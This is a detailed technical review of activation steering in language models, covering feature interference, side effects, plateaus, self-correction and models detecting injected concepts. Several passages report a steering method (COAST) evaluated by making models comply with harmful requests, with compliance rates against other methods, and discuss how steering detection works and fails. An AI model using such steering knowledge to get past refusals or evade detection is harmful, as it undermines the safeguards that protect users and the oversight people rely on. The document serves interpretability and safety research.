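If v is exactly the target feature's direction, steering raises the target's reading by α. It changes every other feature's reading by α times that feature's overlap with v, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If a sarcasm feature has an overlap of 0.1 with joy, steering toward joy at α = 5 adds 0.5 to the sarcasm reading, even if nothing in the text is sarcastic.

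If a million features pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B, their overlaps with v would follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose an active feature has a reading of 1. At α = 16, a false reading reaches 1 if the overlap is at least 1/16, which is four standard deviations. About 32 of the million features would have an overlap that large. At α = 32, two standard deviations are enough, and about 23,000 features would reach that threshold.

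| α | Unrelated features pushed to 1 by steering alone | Unrelated features reading 1 or more if 256 others are active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 0 | 170 |
| 16 | 32 | 2,300 |
| 24 | 3,800 | 13,000 |
| 32 | 23,000 | 37,000 |

The middle column predicts clean steering at low strength and a sudden collapse at high strength. If later layers ignore readings well below 1, steering at α = 8 does no visible harm. But doubling α from 16 to 32 multiplies the number of full false readings by about 700, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast. Steering also pushes just as many features down by 1 or more, which would cancel any that were active.

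These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly each must be active to have an effect. The last column shows how much the count depends on the assumptions. With 256 other features active at a reading of 1, the activation has length about 16, so α = 16 is a relative strength of c = 1. Those features already interfere with one another before any steering, and the count rises more gradually.

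Normalisation further complicates the prediction. It divides true and false readings by the same number, so false readings keep their usual size while true ones shrink. The model may then fail to detect real features against the normal background, instead of detecting many false ones. This failure looks much like the overload described earlier.

Training can influence which features overlap, but it can't reduce the average overlap below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between directions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound implies a typical overlap of at least about 1/64, which is the same as for random directions.

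### Steering makes rare collisions common

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks' features overlapped only when each feature was rarely active. Steering breaks that condition by keeping one feature active all the time.

Shi and colleagues give an example of two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A readout with a threshold can usually tell them apart, but when both are equally active, they cancel and the readout detects neither. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 0.01%. Steering that holds the first feature at its normal active level raises this a hundredfold, to 1%, because the first is now active whenever the second is. This happens even though the steering vector is exact and no stronger than the feature's natural activity.

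### Real features overlap unevenly

Related features in real models often point in similar directions, rather than random ones, and are active at the same time, so a push towards a crowded region moves many of them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because the relationships between them matter. If a joy vector also strengthens gratitude, the side effect may reflect a useful relationship between the two.

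Some overlaps between apparently unrelated features are also large. In two small models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025, *Signal in the Noise*) used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features whose directions overlapped although their descriptions had little in common. When they steered along one feature of each pair, the model's next-word predictions moved towards words associated with the other. The predictions moved further when the overlap was larger, even after controlling for similarity of meaning.

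The highest band of overlap tested started at 0.4. At that overlap, a false reading reaches 1 at α = 2.5, a strength at which the random model predicts no full false readings. Steering a feature with close neighbours may therefore affect those neighbours at every strength.

Gong and colleagues also found many of the same overlapping pairs in both models, and some of the effects carried over to much larger models. If features overlapped only by chance, separately trained models wouldn't share the same overlaps. Some pairs may reflect associations that the feature descriptions miss, since language models rated 27.7% of 459,229 shared pairs as plausibly linked.

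The evidence that overlap causes the side effects is less consistent for vectors built with another method. Gong and colleagues built some vectors from gradients, which point in the direction that most changes a chosen token's score. These vectors had roughly ten times the effect of the autoencoder directions, but their effect hardly depended on the measured overlap.

### Pricing a push by its direction

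*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published in May 2026, gives a formula for the total disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues scale activations to length 1 and write h for the original activation and x for the steered one. Steering changes the reading of a feature f by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change, so that rises and falls both count, and averaging over the features gives the collateral damage:

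(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ determines how much damage a shift does in each direction. If features are spread evenly, the damage is proportional to the squared distance moved, whatever the direction. If they cluster, a shift of the same size does far more damage in some directions than in others. Suppose that in two dimensions Σ weights the first axis by 1 and the second by 0.01. A shift of 0.5 then does damage of 0.25 along the first axis and 0.0025 along the second.

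Since nobody has a full list of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from ordinary activations. At each place where they steer, they record activations for 100,000 tokens of web text, rescale each activation h to length 1, and average hhᵀ. This gives a larger penalty to steering along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. They considered building Σ from sparse autoencoder features, but this would require a good autoencoder for every layer, and a simple sum over features would ignore which ones are active together.

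To check whether the formula tracks real harm, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 14B at a range of strengths and compared the damage the formula calculates with accuracy on six short benchmarks. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on all six. But stronger steering increases the calculated damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of how far the activation moved would correlate with accuracy in such a test. They don't report the correlation for plain squared distance, which would show whether including Σ improves it.

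The formula also counts harm that overlap doesn't cause. Even if all the features were at right angles, rotating an activation by 45° towards an inactive target would shrink every active feature's reading to 0.71 of its original value, and the formula would count each drop as damage. It therefore measures interference between features and the weakening of the original content together.

### COAST against plain rotation

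Nguyen and colleagues built a steering method called COAST around this formula. If the possible activations are points on a globe with the target direction at the north pole, then choosing how closely the steered activation should align with the target fixes a latitude. Plain rotation goes due north until it reaches that latitude. COAST starts where plain rotation stops, then moves east or west along the latitude to reduce the damage. If Σ weights every direction equally, moving sideways doesn't reduce the damage, and COAST becomes plain rotation.

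The researchers tested COAST by using it to make four models comply with harmful requests. They wanted to avoid the trade-off between compliance and performance that other methods showed on Gemma 2 9B. Adding a vector made that model comply with 30–40% of the requests but reduced its benchmark performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering preserved performance, but the model complied with fewer than 10% of the requests. Across the four models, COAST improved compliance by up to 30% over Angular Steering. It also improved accuracy by up to 20% over vector addition at the same level of compliance.

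Those comparisons change several things at once, but comparing COAST with plain rotation isolates the effect of Σ. The table averages each method's results over the full range of steering settings.

| Model | Compliance, rotation | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
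| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Σ makes almost no difference. This test may understate how much Σ could help, because COAST takes only one small step along the latitude. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where rotation did better than COAST to imperfect optimisation. Still, most of COAST's advantage over addition must come from what it shares with rotation.

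One likely source is a rule that limits how far each activation can move. Both methods can reduce or reverse an activation's alignment with the target, but they never increase its magnitude. An activation almost at right angles to the target therefore barely moves, whereas addition pushes every activation by the same amount. The comparison with Angular Steering has another confound, because Angular Steering used one direction for the whole model, while COAST and rotation used a separate direction at each location.

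Even a large improvement from using Σ wouldn't specifically support the interference account. Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ without identifying any features, so success would show only that ordinary activation statistics help to choose a safer push. A model could be sensitive to movement along heavily used directions simply because those directions carry a lot of information.

How COAST uses those statistics could still help separate the two accounts of steering failure. If unnatural activations cause the harm, steering should be riskiest along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary, because even a short move takes the activation outside its usual range. COAST does roughly the opposite and penalizes movement along heavily used directions. Comparing Σ with its inverse, at the same angle and length, would show which weighting predicts harm better. Aparin and Gaintseva found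 that turning the remaining content along high-variance directions did more damage than turning it along random ones, which fits COAST's choice.

### Predicting the side effects on 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing overlap directly, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used difference-of-means vectors to steer three models towards around 50 behaviours each, from giving thorough answers to detecting harmful intent, and kept the strength below the point where text degenerated. Another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

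Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A random vector overlaps other features by chance as much as a real steering vector of the same length does, so chance overlap can't explain most side effects at these strengths.

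*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector had a negligible effect on formality, politeness and sentiment in two models, though the test measured only the trait being steered.

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects with the formula α⟨v, f_j⟩, where f_j is the direction in which the model reads behaviour j. This direction may differ from the vector that produces the behaviour, so they estimated it by training a linear probe to predict the behaviour's score from activations on unsteered text. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors whose effects had been held out.

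| Basis of the prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Overlap between steering vector and reading direction | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The same, allowing for the layers in between | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Reliability of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Overlap with the reading direction predicts side effects, but far less accurately than the measurements would allow. Imperfect probes cause part of the shortfall. Ong and colleagues improved the predictions by also modelling how the vector changes over the next four or five layers, using a linear map learned from unsteered text. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50–58% of the time.

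People often check for side effects by measuring the similarity between steering vectors, but this explained at most 23% of the variation in them. Two vectors are equally similar whichever one we steer with, so similarity alone would predict effects with the same sign both ways. In Gemma 3 4B, however, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Overlap between steering vectors and separate reading directions could account for this, because it needn't be the same both ways.

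The side effects also had much more structure than random crosstalk would produce. A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to longer, more explanatory ones, accounted for about 64% of their variation. A joy vector might therefore affect many of the 67 scores mainly by making answers more elaborate. Response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern involves more than word count.

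Overlap between steering vectors doesn't fully explain the side effects. If it did, making the vectors perpendicular should remove the side effects, but *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that this helped when steering several traits at once without eliminating the interference. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors for different personality traits to be strictly perpendicular made steering substantially weaker, so the component they shared evidently contributed to the intended effect.

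Some of the overlap may also come from the examples used to build the vectors, rather than from the model's features. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, the data for warmth and sycophancy contained hardly any examples that the model represented as warm but not sycophantic. Vectors built from such data will overlap even if the model has two well-separated features.

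### Overlap as a weakness in other networks

The clearest evidence that overlap can cause failures comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that had to represent many classes in fewer dimensions, such as 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They used only the overlaps to calculate which small change to the input should best push the network from one class to another.

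They then ran a standard attack algorithm to find harmful changes, without giving it any information about the overlaps. The changes it found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with about zero for random changes. When two networks arranged their features differently, attacks on one worked on the other 5% of the time, and this rose to 98% as the arrangements became alike. Image classifiers with a similar bottleneck also showed the predicted pattern.

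Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary. Interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never contains. Steering can also create unusual combinations, but computing a difference of means doesn't involve searching for the most harmful one. The attacks therefore show the worst that overlap can do, and an ordinary steering vector may do much less damage.

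Training against such attacks can reduce overlap, but the network may lose features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, to store in 20 dimensions. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. If language models behaved the same way, training them to tolerate disturbances might make steering cleaner by leaving them with fewer features.

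### What a direct test would need

A direct test would steer a model whose features are known, such as a small transformer trained on data with planted features. Using the exact feature direction as the steering vector would rule out estimation error. Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the features in their synthetic data and found that SNR was unrelated to the maximum overlap between them, but they didn't steer a model with the resulting vectors.

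The experiment would vary how much the target feature overlaps with other features while holding fixed the relative steering strength, the angle by which steering rotates the activation, and the distance from ordinary activations. Otherwise, a change in text quality could come from overload or from an unnatural activation. The predicted false reading for feature j is α⟨v, f_j⟩, where α is the steering strength, v is the steering vector and f_j is the feature's direction. This can be calculated before steering. If interference causes the side effects, the features with the largest predicted readings should change first as α rises, and random vectors that overlap equally with those features should disturb them just as much.

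The most informative test would be to subtract ⟨v, f_j⟩f_j from v, which removes the vector's overlap with one unrelated feature. With an overlap of 0.1, this lowers the target's reading by only 1%, so steering should work almost as well. If the side effect on that feature disappears while the others remain, overlap caused it. If it persists, it comes from how later layers process the vector.

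## Does the network filter out small pushes and resist large ones?

Language models damp small random disturbances to their activations, and they react slightly more to a push along a single feature than to one spread over two. One large model sometimes abandons an answer that steering has driven off topic and starts again. Some models can report that they have been steered, especially after training. These effects arise under different conditions, and training models to report steering made those models easier to steer, so the effects are not good evidence of a single defence against steering.

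### Why overlapping features need error correction

Interference does little harm in a network that only stores overlapping features, but it can build up in one that computes with them, because each layer works from the previous layer's false readings and adds its own. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks that combine overlapping features by logical operations, such as "French AND formal". A single layer can compute many of these combinations with few neurons, but its results are slightly wrong, and the error can grow exponentially through a stack of such layers. If each layer tripled the error, a false reading of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, close to the reading of 1 for an active feature.

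Hänni and colleagues prevent errors from accumulating by placing an error-correction layer after every computing layer. This layer reduces small errors in the features to much smaller ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives another construction that removes the error and so works at any depth. An earlier design was limited to a single layer because its error accumulated. These are proofs about networks with specially constructed weights, and Hänni and colleagues also assume that every feature is either on or off and that few are on at once. Trained language models may therefore work differently.

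Error correction can use the gap between "off" and "on". Suppose a layer turns every reading below 0.3 into 0 and every reading above 0.7 into 1, and stretches the values in between to cover the range from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when steering gives an inactive joy feature a partial reading that then passes through several such layers.

| Reading after steering | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
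|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

If the network corrects errors, steering should have little effect below a threshold and a rapidly growing effect above it, and the threshold should be sharper when more layers follow the steered one. The network should also remove some of the random error in a badly estimated steering vector, because that error shifts many features slightly, while the useful part of the vector is concentrated on the target.

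A slow start in a steering curve isn't enough to show that the network corrects small pushes. The curve also starts slowly in the toy model behind *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which has no later layers to correct them. But in that model, the log-odds of the target concept, log(F/(1 − F)), where F is its probability, start rising immediately. With error correction, even the log-odds would stay nearly flat until steering reached the threshold.

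### Flat regions around natural activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, looked for such a flat stretch in GPT-2 small. They took activations from near the start of the model, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they rotated artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed straight away.

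A plateau of 40° doesn't mean that steering by 40° is safe. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, perplexity rose eightfold at a setting that turns activations by only 30° if they start at right angles to the steering vector. They steered much larger models towards a meaningful direction, and did so late in the network, where fewer layers remain to correct the change.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that turning an activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than turning it in a random direction. They had expected this because the difference between two real activations should involve fewer features than a random direction, with a larger change in each. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result because a better random baseline might explain much of the effect.

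Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, shifted activations in small steps from one prompt's value towards another's. In one example, they went from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same text with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, changed abruptly around the middle, and then barely changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions with sharp boundaries, while similar prompts share a region.

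They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and with model size. Models therefore learn stable regions during training rather than getting them from the transformer's design. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

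### Are single features easier to move than mixtures?

Plateaus alone don't show that a network corrects errors, because it could be insensitive to all small changes. To correct interference without losing real information, a network must respond more to a change in one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by comparing pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures of two.

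They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. In one test, they took a direction for wealth and another for gender, both built by the difference of means. They rotated an early activation towards the wealth direction at constant length and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this movement, taken as the median over 30 short texts, passes a threshold. They set the threshold at half the maximum response to whichever of the two directions had the smaller maximum. They then measured the angle for the gender direction and for a range of mixtures, and fitted an exponent p to the equation

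(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for wealth and gender alone. The angle φ sets the mixture, from pure wealth at 0° to pure gender at 90°, and θ is the plateau-breaking angle for that mixture. Dividing by sin θ₁ and sin θ₂ corrects for any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p measures only how mixtures compare with the pure directions.

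Suppose both directions are equally sensitive and we split a push of length 1 evenly between them, so that each receives 0.71. With p = 2, the sum is 0.71² + 0.71² = 1, the same as for a push of length 1 along one direction. With p = 3, the sum is only 0.71³ + 0.71³ = 0.71, so the split push must be stronger to break the plateau.

| Exponent p | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
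| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 3.4 | 15% |
| No limit | 41% |

With p = 2, a network can be more sensitive in some directions than in others, but it can't favour every feature over mixtures of features. The response depends on a sum of squares, which has at most as many independent axes as the activation has dimensions. Superposition involves more features than that. And if the axes differ in sensitivity, a mixture of two sensitive features produces a larger response than a single insensitive feature. This limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

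Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a p above 2 for three kinds of direction that might match the model's features, and close to 2 for three kinds that should not:

| Type of direction in Gemma 2 9B | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
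| Average differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Main directions of variation in ordinary activations | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The differences between unrelated activations are the most informative control because they come from real activations, as the concept directions do, but the texts in each pair don't differ by any consistent concept. The result for concept directions held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held when the researchers steered at other layers, used other texts, measured the response differently or added the vector instead of rotating towards it.

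The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be only about 5% larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that p would be higher for the model's true features, which their directions only approximate. In a toy network built to remove noise from known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. They put little weight on these exact values because the toy network differs greatly from a language model.

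They also give other explanations. Plateaus might come from a general robustness learned in training that is unrelated to interference, or from a mechanism that returns slightly unnatural activations to the range that text produces. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by searching for the highest p didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature.

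No one has yet shown that this filtering improves ordinary steering, which usually acts on the middle layers and on many tokens. Filtering could explain why random perpendicular vectors had so little effect in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. But the same would happen in a network with no filtering if the random vectors had little overlap with the directions that control the trait.

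### Restarting an answer under steering

A model can also recover from steering after it has started writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it along a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, though it still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

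The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They count a case only if the model explicitly restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of answers. The gap may be due to size, but Llama 3.3 70B also differed from most of the others in design and training.

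Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text repetitive, so recovery is not a general defence against large pushes. McKenzie and colleagues chose a strength for each feature at which the first attempt averaged 30 out of 100, which probably made recoveries more frequent than in ordinary use. When they used the same strength for every feature, the highest recovery rate was 1.0%.

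Steering caused the restarts, since the models never restarted in 7,892 answers without it. Vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. The researchers also found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. The 26 features also affected recovery on new prompts, but some seem to concern the structure of a conversation more than its topic.

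Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, without the model detecting the steering vector, and continued steering makes recovery harder. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. These restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

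It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after it restarts. In 447 cases of recovery, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4. With no opening, it scored 8.7. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Some of it may also be a selection effect, because a case counted as a recovery only if the answer had improved, while the comparison continuations were not selected for improvement.

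Much of this resistance comes from the model reading its own text as it writes. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the topic if it drifted raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Models that report an injected concept

A model could detect and report a steering vector without correcting its effects, so detection is a separate ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested detection in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. The vector for a word such as "dust" was the activation for "Tell me about dust" minus the average activation for the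 same request with other words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answer or produced garbled text. The vectors didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards "yes". Random vectors were harder to detect. The model reported 9 out of 100 random vectors when they were as long as a concept vector injected at strength 8, which is four times the strength used for the main results.

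*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. In the layers soon after the injection, many features respond more strongly as the push grows, each to its own range of directions. Together they suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". When the researchers returned 200 of these gate features to their unsteered values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends mostly on later layers, so a model can detect an injection and still misidentify the concept.

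The ability depends on how developers train the model after its initial training on text. In one open model family, training on example answers wasn't enough, and models could distinguish injected trials from normal ones only after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Refusal training also seems to hide the ability. Removing the direction that controls refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

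Prompts can also have large but unpredictable effects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models could detect steering applied only during an earlier turn of the conversation. Including information about introspection in the prompt improved detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

A model that correctly reports an injection may have detected only that something is unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from steering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

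### Training a model to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, worked out how detectable a steering vector should be. They assume that unsteered activations follow a bell curve in every direction, with mean μ and covariance Σ, the matrix that describes how activations vary between similar prompts. The best detector for a known vector v then computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

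and reports steering when s exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a matched filter. Its signal is the amount by which steering shifts s, and its noise is the ordinary variation of s between prompts:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. At α = 1, a steering vector of length 1 has an SNR of 0.5 along the first axis and 2 along the second. Steering is therefore easiest to detect in directions where activations normally vary little. The steering method COAST avoids heavily used directions, so it may make steering easier to detect.

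This SNR predicts how detectable the push is, not how well it changes behaviour. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 9% of injections at an SNR of 1, 37% at 2, 75% at 3 and 95% at 4. Doubling the steering strength can therefore raise the detection rate from 37% to 95%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, training them on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models raised false alarms on unsteered prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. The formula explains why there is a threshold but not why it is this abrupt. A matched filter that caught 56% of injections at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2 would also catch about 29% at α = 0.5 and have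 a false alarm rate of about 10%.

The trained models also didn't detect every kind of steering. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of vectors made by other methods when these pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-of-means vector. It detected at most 9% of those whose cosine similarity to that vector was below 0.3, and none of the random ones. Unlike the models Singh and colleagues tested, it had learned to recognise one family of vectors rather than unusual activations in general.

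### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether detecting steering helps a model resist it by steering five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The table shows how often each model gave the chosen wrong answer, averaged over strengths from 4 to 32.

| Model | Detection after training | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
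| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Steering worked better on every model after the training, partly because the original models often became incoherent under strong steering. At α = 32, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't contain the chosen error. The trained models stayed fluent, so the training had made them more resistant to this kind of damage without blocking the intended effect of steering.

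The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems. Weaker knowledge may have made wrong answers easier to induce, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detection.

The way the trained Gemma model detects steering helps explain why detection doesn't make it resistant. As the change caused by the steering vector passes through the later layers, it gradually turns towards a direction shared by all the injected concepts, and the model uses that direction to report steering. Nothing in this process subtracts the steering vector, so it can still influence the answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering, instead of only reporting it.

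Studies of plateaus and restarts also used versions of Gemma 2 9B. The model responded more to single features than to mixtures, but it recovered from steering in less than 1% of answers and reported no injections before it was trained to report them. A model can therefore have feature-specific plateaus while almost never recovering from steering or reporting injections.

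## Does steering put the network in states it was never trained on?

The main rival to the noisy-channel explanation is that steering damages text by creating unnatural activations, which training gave the later layers no reason to handle sensibly. There is good evidence that steering creates such activations, but weaker evidence that they cause the damage.

The account usually depends on the assumption that natural activations lie close to a manifold, a smooth and often curved surface inside a larger space. For example, the Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. A straight tunnel from London to Tokyo starts and ends on that surface but runs through rock in between. Adding a vector also moves an activation in a straight line, so it can take the activation off a curved manifold even when the vector points towards another natural activation.

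### No prompt reproduces a steered activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation.

The proof considers the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of another. Under the proof's assumptions, this distance varies so smoothly with the model's weights that it is either zero for all possible weights or nonzero with probability one for randomly drawn weights. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Ordinary training preserves the result. Because the possible prompts can be listed one by one, the probability that the steered activation matches the natural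 activation of any of them is also zero.

The theorem covers both random vectors and the difference of means. Someone could still force a match at one token by using the exact difference between two prompts' activations as the vector, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that makes the model sound evil, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one produces the target activation. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on every steered activation. When the researchers instead chose the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model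 answered it as it would without steering.

A second search tried prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it does when steered. But the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

### Why an exact match is the wrong test

The theorem applies to harmless steering too. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so text can produce only a finite number of activations at a given layer. Adding a joy vector at α = 0.000001 would almost surely create an activation that no prompt produces, even though it would be very close to one that a prompt does produce. Since steering this weak does no visible harm, the lack of a matching prompt can't explain why strong steering does harm.

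An explanation needs a measure of distance from natural activations and a reason why output gets worse as that distance grows. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance to future work. Their experiments do compare distances, but at the steered layer the distance from the original activation is just the length of the vector they added.

The original prompt stayed the nearest even at high strength, but this doesn't show that the steered activation stayed close to it. The activation h′ of another prompt becomes nearer than the original h only if

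2α⟨v, h′ − h⟩ > ‖h′ − h‖²

If changing a word moves the activation at right angles to v, the left side is zero at every strength, so the steered activation always stays closer to the original text's activation than to the changed text's.

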